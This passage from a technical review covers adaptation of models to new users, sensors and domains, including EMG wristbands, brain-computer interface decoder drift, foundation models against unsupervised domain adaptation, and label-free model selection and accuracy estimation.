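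Le and colleagues also gave each user an adapter, a small extra network of 2,201 parameters placed before the shared one. The adapter changed the error rate by less than a point, which is within the noise. Because they fine-tuned the shared network at the same time, the result doesn't show how well the adapter would work alone, which is what matters for a device with little memory.

The biggest limit is the fixed list of sentences. The five test sentences were absent from the new user's calibration but present in the other volunteers' data. When the group removed them from that data too, the error rate rose to 78.6%, worse than the 60.3% of a crude method that picks the closest match among the user's own recordings of all 50 sentences. Calibration fitted the model to a new face, but the model could only recognise sentences it had been trained on. This would be enough for a user who needs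 a fixed set of commands or phrases.

### Meta's wristband

Kaifosh and Reardon trained their models on so many people that calibrating to a new user becomes optional. Users of their wristband hold their fingers together as if around a pen and write in the air or on a surface. The largest handwriting model learned from 6,527 people. Twenty new users then wrote a median of 20.9 words a minute without calibration. Another group, using the same grip with no pen and no decoder, reached 25.1 words a minute. People type about 36 words a minute on a phone.

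The group then fine-tuned the whole model for each of 40 new people. Starting from a model trained on 6,400 others, 20 minutes of a person's own data reduced the median error rate by 16%. Personal data help far more per minute than other people's. For a model trained on just 25 people, 20 minutes from the user helped as much as 14,000 extra minutes from others. For a model trained on 200 people, about one minute from the user was enough to match 14,000 extra minutes from others. The improvement from personalising still shrank as the model was trained on more people, because there was less left to correct.

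Adapting the largest model to each person with 20 minutes of their data helped 88% of the 40 people and cut the typical person's error rate by 8%. People for whom the general model worked worst gained the most. For some people whose error rates were already low, adaptation raised them, which is negative transfer. Stopping the training early prevented much of this, but it requires setting aside part of the user's data to decide when to stop. Kaifosh and Reardon suggest offering calibration only to users who struggle, which would spare everyone else the 20 minutes.

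Personalising a model to one person also usually makes it less accurate for others. When tested on other people, personalised models beat the general model in only 7% of pairs, and error rates rose by about 9% on average. People who share a device therefore each need their own copy of the model.

### Personalising without labels

EMG-UP, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, uses the new person's unlabelled recordings and needs no source data. It first trains the network to predict parts of a recording's representation from other parts, with each recording used both forwards and reversed in time. It then self-trains on predictions with a confidence above 0.8. On recordings from 193 people, the full method raised accuracy from 62.1% to 71.4%. On a smaller collection, self-training alone reached 69.4% with the confidence filter and 66.2% without it, compared with 60.2% for the source-only model.

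These results need some caution. One of the methods that EMG-UP beat used the new user's labels and still reached only 67.9%, so it probably used them poorly. The reported step size for adaptation is 10⁻⁷, which may be a misprint. With the training method used, a parameter would move by only about 0.001 in 10,000 steps, and it is hard to see how such a small change could add nine points.

### When the signal changes overnight

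A calibration session fits the model to one person on one day. The fit can get worse on later days because a wristband goes back on in a slightly different place each morning, and signals from electrodes in the brain change even though the electrodes stay in place.

*Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* (Wilson, Stein and colleagues, 2025) covers 73 sessions over five years with one clinical trial participant who has paralysis. Two electrode arrays in the part of the brain that controls the hand recorded neural activity while the participant tried to move a cursor to targets. A decoder, a model that turns brain signals into commands, estimated the cursor's velocity.

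A simple description of an electrode is that its firing rate depends on the intended direction θ:

$$r=b+m\cos(\theta-\theta_p).$$

The baseline b can drift within minutes, which re-estimating the mean corrects. The preferred direction $\theta_p$, the movement direction for which the electrode records the most firing, also changes over days. If it changes from right to up, the old decoder decodes an attempt to move up as an attempt to move right. This is a concept shift, and re-estimating the mean doesn't correct it. In one pair of sessions, the old decoder explained none of the variation in the intended movement even with updated means, while a refitted decoder explained about half.

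After one or two weeks, the typical share of variation explained (R²) fell from 0.39 to 0.21, even with the means corrected. Without that correction, the cursor also drifted with a typical force of 79% of the user's strongest push, which makes control almost impossible.

The usual remedy is another calibration session, often every day, during which the user can't do anything else with the device. Wilson and colleagues avoid this by guessing what the user was aiming at:

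1. The old decoder produces a noisy cursor path from the day's brain signals.
2. A hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen state from a series of observations, estimates the probability of each possible target at every moment. A cursor that moves steadily towards one corner is probably heading for something there.
3. The system retrains the decoder on the inferred targets, giving more weight to the moments when the inference is confident.

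Recalibrating a decoder on inferred targets is a form of self-training, but it also uses knowledge from outside the decoder, namely that people move cursors in predictable ways. In a simulation of 60 days of drift, reaching a target took 9.6 seconds with the original decoder and 1.5 seconds with daily supervised recalibration. Inferred targets also gave 1.5 seconds with daily updates, but 7.9 seconds with a single update covering all 60 days.

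Daily updates worked less well for a method that aligns each day's brain activity with the day before. It took about twice as long as supervised recalibration, and the cursor was uncontrollable in some sessions. Each alignment adds a small error, and the method doesn't remove earlier ones. With inferred targets, users correct these errors by steering the cursor back when it veers off, so the path still ends near the true target.

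The participant then controlled a cursor over one month with inferred targets and no supervised recalibration, and did better than with either alignment or a decoder that updated only its means. Drift was not steady. The decoder with fixed weights took 6.8 seconds per target on day 14 but 3.6 seconds on day 28, apparently because brain activity had partly returned to its earlier pattern. The live test involved one person and a task with known rules, and speech has fewer such regularities.

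For implanted speech decoders, *Decoding the decoder* (2026) reports that error rates on days after the end of training were about 6 percentage points higher at first, and 10 to 13 points higher as more time passed. Correcting the signal separately for each day helped a lot but didn't remove the difference. One way to get labels during normal use is to ask the user. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a review, describes a home system that updates itself on sentences the user has confirmed as correct using their eyes. This replaces some calibration sessions, but it requires effort from the user, and a system that learns only from confirmed sentences may get too few examples of the sentences it decodes poorly.

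Decoding gestures from muscle signals may not require new labels for each session. Odeyemi and Zhang (2026), in *Recognition and Label-Free Adaptation Across Recording Sessions in Surface-EMG Gesture Decoding*, found that matching the statistics of the network's features to a second session helped every person and recovered about as much accuracy as one labelled repetition of each gesture. For a watch, correcting the sensor's position can serve the same purpose.

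### Forgetting earlier gestures and fittings

Repeated updates can also erase what the model learned earlier. A personal device doesn't need to stay accurate for other people, but its owner will notice if a short session on five gestures makes the other 45 less accurate, or if adapting to the band's position on Tuesday undoes Monday's adaptation.

There are two common defences. Replay mixes stored examples from earlier sessions into each update. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) instead penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most before:

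$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{c}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{old}})^2,$$

where $F_i$ estimates how much the old performance depends on parameter i, and c sets the strength of the penalty. EWC needs no stored recordings, but if the model has to change a great deal for the new user, the penalty holds it back. Touko, Ellis and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for EMG-Based Gesture Recognition*, report that replay made updates more stable when data were scarce. According to *Cross-User Adaptation for sEMG Gesture Recognition via Continual Learning* (2026), which compares both defences with plain fine-tuning, researchers have developed them almost entirely on other types of network than the recurrent ones common for muscle signals. Results from image recognition may therefore not carry over.

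Replay takes little storage on a wristband, since one repetition of each of 52 gestures is only a few minutes of signal. Keeping that signal on the owner's device also avoids most of the privacy problem that prevents companies from shipping everyone's source data.

### Users who adapt to the model

People change their movements when a device misreads them, which the methods so far don't take into account. Kaifosh and Reardon's testers improved after a practice round although the model stayed the same. A supervisor coached them with tips such as "write more continuously", and they found movements that the model decoded well. Calibrating on the first day may therefore fit the model to a beginner's movements that the user gives up within the hour. Calibrating after some practice would probably be better.

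If the model and the user both adapt, they can overshoot. Suppose a cursor moves only half as far as the user intends. If the user pushes twice as hard next time and the decoder also doubles its response, the cursor goes twice as far as intended. *Fine-Tuning Strategies for Continual Online EEG Motor Imagery Decoding* (2025) cites evidence that some stability in the decoder helps people learn to control it. Updating the decoder between sessions instead of during them is one way to provide this stability.

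Designers can also help the user do more of the adapting. In *Visual Feedback of Pattern Separability Improves Myoelectric Decoding Performance* (2025), a display shows prosthesis users their gestures as clusters of points, with a cursor marking the current muscle signal. If two clusters overlap, the user can try slightly different movements until the clusters separate. This makes the muscle signals themselves easier to classify, which changing the model's parameters could not do.

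It is difficult to measure how much the person and the decoder each contribute. In an experiment by Madduri and colleagues, people used their forearm muscles to keep a cursor on a moving target while the decoder kept updating. The decoder's learning rate affected both performance and how people behaved. *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Waggoner, 2026) argues that the experiment measures how the person and decoder change together, and can't in general isolate the rule by which the person adapts. Developers therefore can't rely on an estimate of that rule from such an experiment to predict how users will respond to a different decoder.

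The same problem affects comparisons on stored recordings, where the user can't react. On Wilson and colleagues' recordings, target inference and alignment performed about equally, and both failed when the sessions were far apart. Target inference performed better than alignment only when a person or a simulated user could respond to the cursor.

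## Adaptation compared with broader training data

Most of the gains from adaptation reported so far are in models trained on a narrow source, such as one scanner, one town or one person. A developer could instead collect labelled data from many devices and places, or start from a foundation model pretrained on a large, varied dataset. Either approach leaves less error for adaptation to correct. With Kaifosh and Reardon's wristband, for example, a user's own data helped less as the number of people in the training data grew.

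### Street scenes from one source or several

Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman (2025), in *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?*, measured how much unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) adds to a vision foundation model (VFM). The task was to assign every pixel of a street image to a class such as road, car or pedestrian. For each class, the intersection over union is

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{\text{pixels correctly assigned to the class}}{\text{pixels assigned to the class}+\text{pixels of the class that the model missed}} .$$

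If a pavement covers 100 pixels and the model marks 100 pixels as pavement, 80 of them correctly, the intersection over union (IoU) is 80/(100 + 20), or about 67%. The mean IoU (mIoU) is the average over all classes, so bicycles count as much as roads.

Every model started from DINOv2, which had trained on about 140 million unlabelled images. The source-only models then trained on labelled street images, either real or synthetic. Labels for the synthetic images are free because software renders the images. The adapted models also trained on unlabelled photographs from Cityscapes, the target dataset. A teacher copy of the network labelled these photographs for a student copy, and its labels counted for less when it was confident about fewer pixels. The student also had to predict the same labels when parts of an image were hidden, and a penalty kept its features close to those of DINOv2.

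| Labelled source data | Source-only mIoU | Adapted mIoU | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One synthetic collection | 71.8 | 79.8 | +8.0 |
| Three synthetic collections | 79.7 | 81.5 | +1.8 |
| Three synthetic collections, one of them swapped | 75.9 | 80.8 | +4.9 |
| One real collection | 77.7 | 80.3 | +2.6 |
| Three real collections | 83.0 | 82.7 | −0.3 |

Adding two synthetic datasets to the training data raised the unadapted model's score by 7.9 points, about as much as adaptation did. Doing both gave less than two points more than either alone. Englert and colleagues attribute adaptation's smaller gain with more data to the limited room for improvement, since a model trained on all the Cityscapes labels scores 85. But adaptation also closed a smaller share of the gap to that score, 34% with three synthetic datasets against 61% with one. This suggests that varied data and adaptation partly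 correct the same errors.

With real images, adding two more collections to the training data raised the score by 5.3 points, twice as much as adaptation did. Using adaptation on top of the broader data then lowered the score by 0.3 points, but the group doesn't report how much scores vary between training runs, so this is probably best read as no effect.

The third row is the best argument for adaptation. Replacing one synthetic collection, UrbanSyn, with another, SynScapes, lowered the source-only model's score by 3.8 points and the adapted model's by only 0.7. Without target labels, a developer couldn't have known which mix suited Cityscapes better, so adaptation protected against a poor choice. With the less suitable mix, adding unlabelled images from four other real collections raised the adapted score further, to 82.2. In the other tests, extra unlabelled images made little difference.

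The group then labelled a little of the target, using 186 Cityscapes images, a sixteenth of the labelled set:

| Labelled source data | Source-only, then 186 target labels | Adapted, then 186 target labels | All target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three synthetic collections | 83.0 | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| Three real collections | 83.5 | 84.7 | 84.7 |

For the synthetic sources, the 186 labels alone added 3.3 points, more than adaptation without labels did. Adaptation and the labels together matched a model that used sixteen times as many labels.

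Specialising a model for Cityscapes could make it less accurate on other streets, so Englert and colleagues also scored the models on WildDash2, a set of varied, difficult driving scenes. Adaptation without labels improved this score in every comparison, for example from 65.5 to 69.0 with one synthetic source. Fine-tuning on the 186 labels could lower it. For the source-only model with three real sources, fine-tuning added half a point on Cityscapes but lowered the WildDash2 score by 2.2 points.

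Englert and colleagues doubt that a gain of a few points justifies the extra training complexity in mainstream self-driving. They see adaptation as a fallback for when the domain gap is large and there are no target labels. The gap they tested was relatively small, because ordinary city streets resemble the source images much more than, say, images from a new type of scanner resemble those from an old one.

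### Better networks and uneven baselines

Switching to a better network can also improve accuracy as much as adaptation does. *UDA-Bench* (Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker, 2024) trained networks of similar size to recognise objects in photographs and tested them on clip art. ResNet-50, the usual network in adaptation research, scored 44.9% without adaptation and 54.5% with the best adaptation method. Swin, a newer design, scored 55.5% without adaptation. The best method improved accuracy by 20% in relative terms with ResNet-50, but by only 7% with Swin. Some of this difference may come from the study's use of each method's original settings, since most of the methods were developed with ResNet-50.

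A better network doesn't always narrow the gap between source and target by much. With photographs of places in the United States as the source and photographs from Asia as the target, Swin scored about six points higher than ResNet-50 on both sets, but the drop from source to target was nearly the same, at 21.1 points with ResNet-50 and 20.6 with Swin.

Kalluri and colleagues also found a reason to distrust published gains. They switched off the adaptation in the code of several methods, which should have left the same source-only model each time, but the accuracies differed considerably because each team had used its own training recipe. When a method is compared with another team's weaker baseline, the reported gain therefore includes the effect of its recipe as well as its adaptation.

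### New hospitals, cameras and countries

Much adaptation research uses photographs, sketches and clip art of the same kinds of object. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, tried the leading methods of the time on shifts that occur in practice, tuning each one on labelled data from domains outside both training and test. The table shows the range across the methods they ran on each task:

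| Task and shift | Source-only | Methods using unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour tissue, new hospital (accuracy, %) | 82.0 | 67.7 to 91.4 |
| Land use from satellites, later years (accuracy in the worst region, %) | 34.8 | 32.1 to 37.8 |
| Animal species, new camera sites (macro-F1, %) | 32.2 | 27.9 to 32.1 |
| Wealth from satellites, new countries (correlation) | 0.49 | 0.30 to 0.45 |
| Wheat heads, new fields (accuracy, %) | 50.5 | 42.7 to 49.3 |

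Only the first two tasks showed clear gains. DANN scored 68.4% on the tumour task, 13.6 points below the source-only model. Yet all of the methods except CORAL beat the source-only model when the group ran them on a standard test with photographs and sketches, so success there says little about a new hospital. (For the animal task, the unlabelled images came from additional camera sites and not from the target sites, which makes it harder.)

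The best result on tumours, 91.4%, came from a method that first trains the network on unlabelled slides, including some from the target hospital, and then on the labelled ones. Adding variety through random changes to the training images, including colour changes that imitate differences in staining, had already raised the source-only model's score from 70.8% to 82.0%. Scores on this task varied by several points between runs, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

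Newer benchmarks try to reduce this noise. In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) built image collections with many more combinations of subject and style, which cut the uncertainty of the average scores by about 73% compared with existing adaptation benchmarks. They created these combinations by redrawing images in artificial styles, which made the images less realistic.

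### Wearables that learn from one person

Adaptation looks much more useful in research on sensor signals. *ADATIME* (2022) compared 11 methods on five collections, each time training on one person or machine condition and adapting to another. These are macro-F1 scores in per cent, averaged over ten transfers, with the settings of each method chosen without target labels (a problem in its own right):

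| Task | Source-only | Average of 11 adaptation methods | Trained on labelled target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities, first collection (UCIHAR) | 65.9 | 85.2 | 100.0 |
| Activities, second collection (WISDM) | 48.6 | 53.3 | 98.0 |
| Activities, third collection (HHAR) | 63.1 | 72.4 | 98.6 |
| Sleep stages | 51.7 | 59.7 | 72.1 |
| Machine faults | 72.5 | 77.8 | 99.4 |

A single source person is about the narrowest training set possible, so the table shows how well adaptation makes up for narrow training data. UCIHAR has data from 30 people, and a watch maker would instead want to know how much adaptation adds when a model trained on 29 of them is used on the 30th. The narrow case still matters for machines, because a factory may have labelled faults from only one machine.

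More recent work on single sources still reports large gains. *Does Source-Free Time-Series Adaptation Really Need Updating the Encoder?* (Meng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a machine-fault model moved from one operating condition to another, where it scored 35.8% without adaptation. Retraining the layers that compute the representation raised the score to 60.8%, while learning a correction to the signal and leaving the network unchanged raised it to 76.3%. The correction changes the strength and timing of each frequency in the signal. It is trained on unlabelled target data to make predictions confident, varied and close to the typical source example of each class.

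Large-scale pretraining has helped less with sensor signals than with photographs. In *A Comprehensive Benchmark of Source-Free Universal Domain Adaptation on Time Series Representations*, Mussard, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) compared three foundation models for signals with four small networks, on new data that also contained unfamiliar activities the model should reject. One foundation model, Mantis, did well on one activity dataset, but the small networks usually matched or beat all three on a second activity dataset and on sleep stages. The researchers froze the foundation models and trained only a small network on top, so full fine-tuning might give a different result.

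### Foundation models for medical images

In medicine, Mazher, Parker and Alexander (2026), in *Towards generalisable foundation models for brain MRI*, describe BrainFound, which starts from DINOv2 and continues training on about 10,000 unlabelled brain scans from 12 public datasets. They then fine-tuned it to recognise Alzheimer's disease, using labels from one cohort of patients at a time. The table gives the AUC on each cohort:

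| Tested on | Labels from the same cohort | Labels from the NACC cohort | Labels from the ADNI cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| NACC | 0.883 | (same) | 0.765 |
| ADNI | 0.810 | 0.830 | (same) |
| OASIS | 0.857 | 0.880 | 0.706 |
| AIBL | 0.732 | 0.799 | 0.732 |

A foundation model fine-tuned on NACC labels did better on each of the other three cohorts than one fine-tuned on that cohort's own labels. This result supports using broad data, but the same foundation model did much worse on OASIS when fine-tuned on ADNI labels, so the choice of labelled data still mattered after pretraining.

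BrainFound's unlabelled pretraining data included scans from all four cohorts, which Mazher and colleagues acknowledge may slightly inflate the results. The model had therefore already learned from the target scanners without labels, much as in unsupervised domain adaptation. A hospital whose scans were not in the pretraining data might see a larger drop in performance. The study also didn't compare BrainFound with an adaptation method, so it doesn't show how much adaptation would add.

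Pretraining has not eliminated scanner bias in pathology models. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, found this bias in foundation models and reduced it with an extra training loss. The method in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* trains small add-on sets of weights, without diagnostic labels, to produce similar representations of the same tissue across several scanners and stains. According to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), one fine-tuning recipe made ten models more robust to scanners and stains without reducing their performance on other tasks. These methods are a form of broader training because they add scanner variety that large numbers of images had not supplied.

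### Telling the model which sensor it has

Varied data can't settle a case in which the same reading means different things on different devices, as when +1 g means a lowered arm on one wrist and a raised arm on the other. If c is the device or its placement, a model that doesn't receive c can at best learn the average,

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_c P(c\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,c) .$$

Suppose the same sensor reading means one posture on the left wrist and another on the right. With equal amounts of data from both wrists, each posture has a probability of one half given that reading, however much data the developer collects. Adding the wrist as an input removes the ambiguity.

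One common way to add it is to let the description rescale the network's internal signals. *Scalable and Trustworthy Earth Observation Foundation Models* (2026) gives the general form for a representation h:

$$h' = \gamma(c)\odot h+\beta(c),$$

where the network learns how the scale γ and the shift β depend on c. For a watch that reads 5% high, γ could be 1/1.05. For a mirrored axis it could be −1, a correction that new normalisation statistics can't make.

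Satellites suit this approach because a few physical numbers describe much of each sensor. *A Genealogy of Foundation Models in Remote Sensing* (2025) gives the example of Landsat-7, with 8 bands, and Sentinel-2, with 13, where a model trained on one doesn't fit the other without changes. *Atomizer* (2025) feeds each measured value into the network with its wavelength, bandwidth and spatial resolution. The network stayed accurate on combinations of sensors that were absent from training, while conventional networks became much less accurate. For a new band between two familiar wavelengths, the network only has to interpolate.

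*Panopticon* (2025) compares adapted models with models designed for any sensor, using sensors absent from Panopticon's pretraining. Models built for one fixed sensor and then adapted often beat earlier any-sensor models, but Panopticon's own any-sensor model beat both kinds in nearly every test. Two of the test sensors were simulated from more detailed images, which reproduces a sensor's wavelengths but probably not all of its noise and optics.

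Words are harder to use than wavelengths. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Chorus*, trained a network to recognise six activities from phones in the left and right trouser pockets, and tested it elsewhere on the body. They then converted a description of the position, such as "belt", into a vector with a general language model and added it to the network's representation. The distance in the table is the maximum mean discrepancy between the new position's signals and those from the pockets:

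| New position | Distance from the pockets | Accuracy, signal only | Accuracy, description added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist | 0.59 | 47.1% | 46.4% |
| Upper arm | 0.87 | 30.2% | 29.7% |
| Belt | 1.57 | 30.0% | 34.8% |

The description helped only for the largest shift. Zhang and colleagues explain that distances between words don't match distances between signals. The wrist is close to the pockets in the sensor data, since both move with a limb, but far from them in the language model's vectors. The small training set probably contributed too, because two pockets give the network only two descriptions to learn from.

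Their system, Chorus, learns the link between descriptions and signals before it uses them:

1. It takes unlabelled source recordings with their descriptions and trains one network to represent the signal and another to represent the description. Each representation has to reproduce both the signal and the description, so the description's representation must carry information about movement.
2. Two penalties keep the descriptions in a compact region and keep different positions apart.
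3. With a few labelled source windows, a small extra network learns how much weight each window should give to the signal and how much to the description. Ambiguous signals lead it to rely more on the description.

On the belt, with labels for 1% of the source data, the signal-only network scored 23.3%. Adding the description in a fixed way gave 29.6%, weighting it window by window gave 35.7%, and the complete system reached 43.1%. The relative gain is large, but the complete system was still wrong more than half the time. REFIT's correction of the sensor axes also failed to make up for differences in body position. Wrong descriptions did limited damage, and accuracy stayed above that of the signal-only network across the range of description errors tested.

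In a live test on an iPhone, Chorus averaged 96.3% and the signal-only network 58.5%. The test was easy: it included only sitting, standing and jogging, and one of the two phone positions was a pocket already used in training. Zhang and colleagues ran the competing adaptation methods without target data, to match Chorus, so the comparison doesn't show which would do better once a new device has collected some recordings.

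### A device that does not exist yet

The case for broader training data is mostly practical. A company can test one model thoroughly and ship it everywhere, and the model doesn't change after the test. Adaptation produces a different model for each hospital or user, with more settings to choose and more ways to fail. In the tumour results, several adaptation methods reduced a model's accuracy from 82% to below 72%.

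Developers cannot collect training data from a scanner that has not been released, and a software update can have the same effect as a new scanner. Varied training data still help if the new device falls within the range of the old ones, and randomly altering the training images can widen that range in ways the developer anticipates. If the device falls outside that range, only its own readings give direct evidence of what has changed.

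Adaptation in use has to wait for readings from the new sensor, so the first patients on a new scanner get the unadapted model, or one adapted on too little data. A description of the sensor is available from the first day, but its usefulness depends on how closely the sensor resembles known ones. Before release, the manufacturer can do better than either by recording the same samples or people on the old and new devices and supplying a conversion with the product.

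## Choosing and checking an adapted model without labels

A hospital that aligns scans from its new scanner with those from its old one has to choose a method, how strongly to align the two, and when to stop training. Each combination gives a different model, and some will beat the source-only model while others will do worse. Without labelled scans from the new scanner, the hospital can't test them to see which is best.

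This difficulty often doesn't show in published results, because researchers usually have the target labels and use them to choose their settings. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, reviewed 49 papers from 2015 to 2021. Of the 35 with official code, 30 used accuracy on the full set of target labels to choose their models. Eight papers named a label-free selection method, but the code for at least five used target labels. When Musgrave and colleagues retested the methods, they found much smaller differences than the papers had reported. On one standard set of photographs, the best method reached 88.7%, DANN 86.7% and the source-only model 81.3%, all tuned with target labels. Choosing without labels reduced accuracy by more than the differences between methods.

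### Two targets that look identical

A better label-free score can't remove the problem entirely. In the example of the watch on the other wrist, if the wearers raise and lower the arm equally often, the two wrists produce identical unlabelled readings with opposite answers. A model that is right on 90% of windows from one wrist is right on 10% from the other. A label-free score depends only on the source data, the model and the unlabelled readings, so it is the same for both wrists. As an estimate of accuracy, it must be off by at least 40 points for one of them.

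Milder shifts leave the same ambiguity. Suppose a rhythmic signal occurs in 90% of walking windows and 30% of standing windows, and the model calls every rhythmic window walking. If the training volunteers walk and stand equally often, 60% of their windows are rhythmic and the model is right 80% of the time. In the unlabelled data from the new wearers, only 42% of windows are rhythmic, which fits two explanations equally well. Under label shift, the new wearers walk 20% of the time and accuracy falls to 74%. Under covariate shift, rhythmic and non-rhythmic windows are each as likely to be walking as they were in training, and accuracy rises to 82%.

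Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that the source distribution and the unlabelled target inputs determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if, together with the assumptions about the shift, they determine $P_T(y\mid x)$ uniquely. Knowing $P_T(y\mid x)$ would also give the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy is as hard as solving the adaptation problem. Every label-free score therefore relies on an assumption about the shift, even if it is unstated.

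### What the label-free scores measure

Source accuracy is the easiest score to compute, but it uses no target data and can keep rising while target accuracy falls, as it did for DANN on the digits.

Weighted validation uses importance weights to turn the error on held-out source examples into an estimate of the target error, but the weights can be very noisy. You, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, therefore compute the weights from the adapted model's representations, where the domains usually overlap more than in the raw inputs. Their method, deep embedded validation (DEV), also corrects for sampling noise. True weights average 1, so the gap between the sample's average and 1 shows how unrepresentative the sample is:

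$$\text{DEV}=\overline{w\ell}+\eta\,(\bar w-1),\qquad \eta=-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w\ell,\,w)}{\mathrm{Var}(w)},$$

where w is an example's weight, ℓ is its loss, and the bars are averages over the held-out source examples.

DEV is least reliable when alignment makes the two domains' representations match without matching their labels. If the representations match perfectly, every true weight is 1 and the weighted error is just the source error. In the example where alignment puts the two domains on the same interval with opposite answers, that error is zero, even though the model is wrong on every target input. Musgrave's group also points out that the formula divides by the variance of the weights, so the score can become enormous when the weights are nearly equal.

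Entropy scores use only the target predictions and favour confident models. InfoMax, a common version, also rewards variety:

$$\text{InfoMax}=H(\bar p)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}H(p_i),$$

where $\bar p$ is the average prediction. This is nearly the same quantity that SHOT maximises in training, so a model trained that way can score well whether or not it is right. The variety term also favours the wrong model for people who sit most of the day. And confidence can be badly misplaced after a shift. Zhao, Liu and Wang (2026), in *CSI-Agent*, trained a network to recognise activities from the way people's movements disturb Wi-Fi signals. On new devices and in new rooms, between 49.6% and 69.2% of the predictions with a confidence above 0.9 were wrong.

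Another way to estimate error without labels is to train the same network twice from different random starting points and measure the share of target inputs on which the two disagree. This can expose mistakes that vary between training runs, but it misses errors that both networks make because they learned from the same source data. If a sensor axis has flipped, for example, both will predict the same wrong posture with high confidence. On a collection of product reviews, Garg's group found that this estimate was off by 17.9 points on average, compared with 2.4 for averaging the model's confidence.

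### A test on brain and chest scans

Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, measured the effect of these weaknesses. They adapted models that classify brain MRI scans as Alzheimer's disease or healthy, and models that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They tested five transfers between MRI collections and two between X-ray collections. For each transfer, they trained nine adaptation methods at three strengths and saved 50 versions of each run, giving 1,350 candidates per transfer. They used each of 13 label-free scores to choose one candidate.

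They also tried combining the scores:

1. Within each adaptation method, find the saved model with the best value of each score. Nine methods and 13 scores give 117 picks, some of them repeated.
2. Average the picks' predicted probabilities for every target scan, and treat the likelier class as a provisional label.
3. Choose the candidate whose predictions match the provisional labels most often, counting both classes equally.

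The results are balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, averaged over the seven transfers:

| Basis for the choice | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| True target labels (the best available model) | 90.8% |
| Agreement across methods and scores | 84.5% |
| DEV-N, a variant of DEV and the best single score | 81.5% |
| Source accuracy | 80.7% |
| InfoMax | 79.8% |

Agreement closed about a third of the gap between the best single score and the best available model. Part of the remaining gap is probably due to luck. One brain collection's test set had only about 100 scans, and the "best available" model is the top scorer among 1,350 candidates on those same scans, which inflates its result. Luck can't explain much of the gap for the chest X-rays, where the test sets are far larger. In the transfer to X-rays of children, the best available model scored 89.7%, agreement 82.1%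 and the best single score 78.8%.

The comparison also makes DEV-N look more useful than it is, since nobody could have known beforehand that it would come first. Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, studied this problem across eleven transfers, including two between different techniques for imaging the retina. They computed the rank correlation between each score and true accuracy, which is 1 if the score puts the models in the right order and −1 if it reverses them. In one retinal transfer, the same score had a correlation of 0.88 among the models from one adaptation method and −0.42 among those from another. In a brain transfer, source accuracy had a correlation of 0.57 among the models from one method, but −0.04 when the group pooled the top candidates from every method.

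In the larger study, averaging the models picked by all the scores worked well on most transfers. On one transfer between two chest X-ray collections, however, the average scored 55.1%, barely better than guessing, while the model picked by the best single score reached 74.9%. The agreement method would probably have chosen badly here too, since it picks the model closest to such an average. The seven-transfer test included this pair of collections only in the opposite direction.

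### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A hospital may also want to know how accurate its chosen model is. Average thresholded confidence (ATC), the method of Garg's group, estimates this as follows:

1. Run the model on labelled source examples that it didn't train on, and measure its accuracy.
2. Record its confidence in each answer, for example the probability of the top class.
3. Find the threshold at which the share of examples above it equals the accuracy.
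4. Run the model on the unlabelled target inputs. The share with a confidence above the threshold is the estimated accuracy.

Suppose a model gets eight of ten source windows right, with confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.62 and 0.55. ATC sets a threshold that eight of these confidences exceed, such as 0.7. If only five of ten target windows exceed 0.7, the estimated target accuracy is 50%. The two source windows below the threshold need not be the two the model got wrong, because ATC matches only the counts. It assumes that the counts still match at the same threshold in the target domain.

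This often works well. Under natural changes to a standard photograph collection, the estimates were off by 0.8 points on average, compared with 6.0 for averaging the confidence. On satellite images, the errors were 2.7 and 12.8 points. The estimates were much less accurate, with errors from 6.6 to 18.3 points, when the target classes contained kinds of object absent from training. A hospital faces a similar problem when its patients have forms of a disease that are missing from the training data.

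Garg and colleagues also analysed a simple model with one reliable feature and one misleading one, like the lesions and the camera tint. In that model, ATC estimates accuracy correctly if only the link between tint and disease changes, but overestimates it if the target contains only the weaker lesions. Any error in the classifier's confidence also carries over to the estimate. For example, if a scanner makes every feature 1.5 times larger, more images pass the threshold and the estimate rises, although the predictions stay the same.

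### Detecting when REFIT has failed

Tang uses ATC to check REFIT's corrections. After each correction, REFIT computes the ATC estimate on the wearer's own windows. If the estimate is too low, the device discards the predictions and prompts the wearer to put the sensor back as it was.

The test covered 2,202 real changes in sensor placement from 65 people. Tang counted a change as recovered if the model's accuracy after correction came within ten points of its accuracy for that person with the sensor in its normal place. The estimate separated recovered from unrecovered changes with an AUC of 0.925 after the correction, up from 0.686 before it. Two other confidence-based estimates improved similarly.

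Most of the test is easy because 1,748 of the changes moved the sensor to another part of the body, where REFIT almost never succeeds. But the improvement also holds for left-right switches alone, where the AUROC rose from 0.553 to 0.914. An estimate made before the correction describes the model on mirrored signals, which gives little indication of whether mirroring can repair them.

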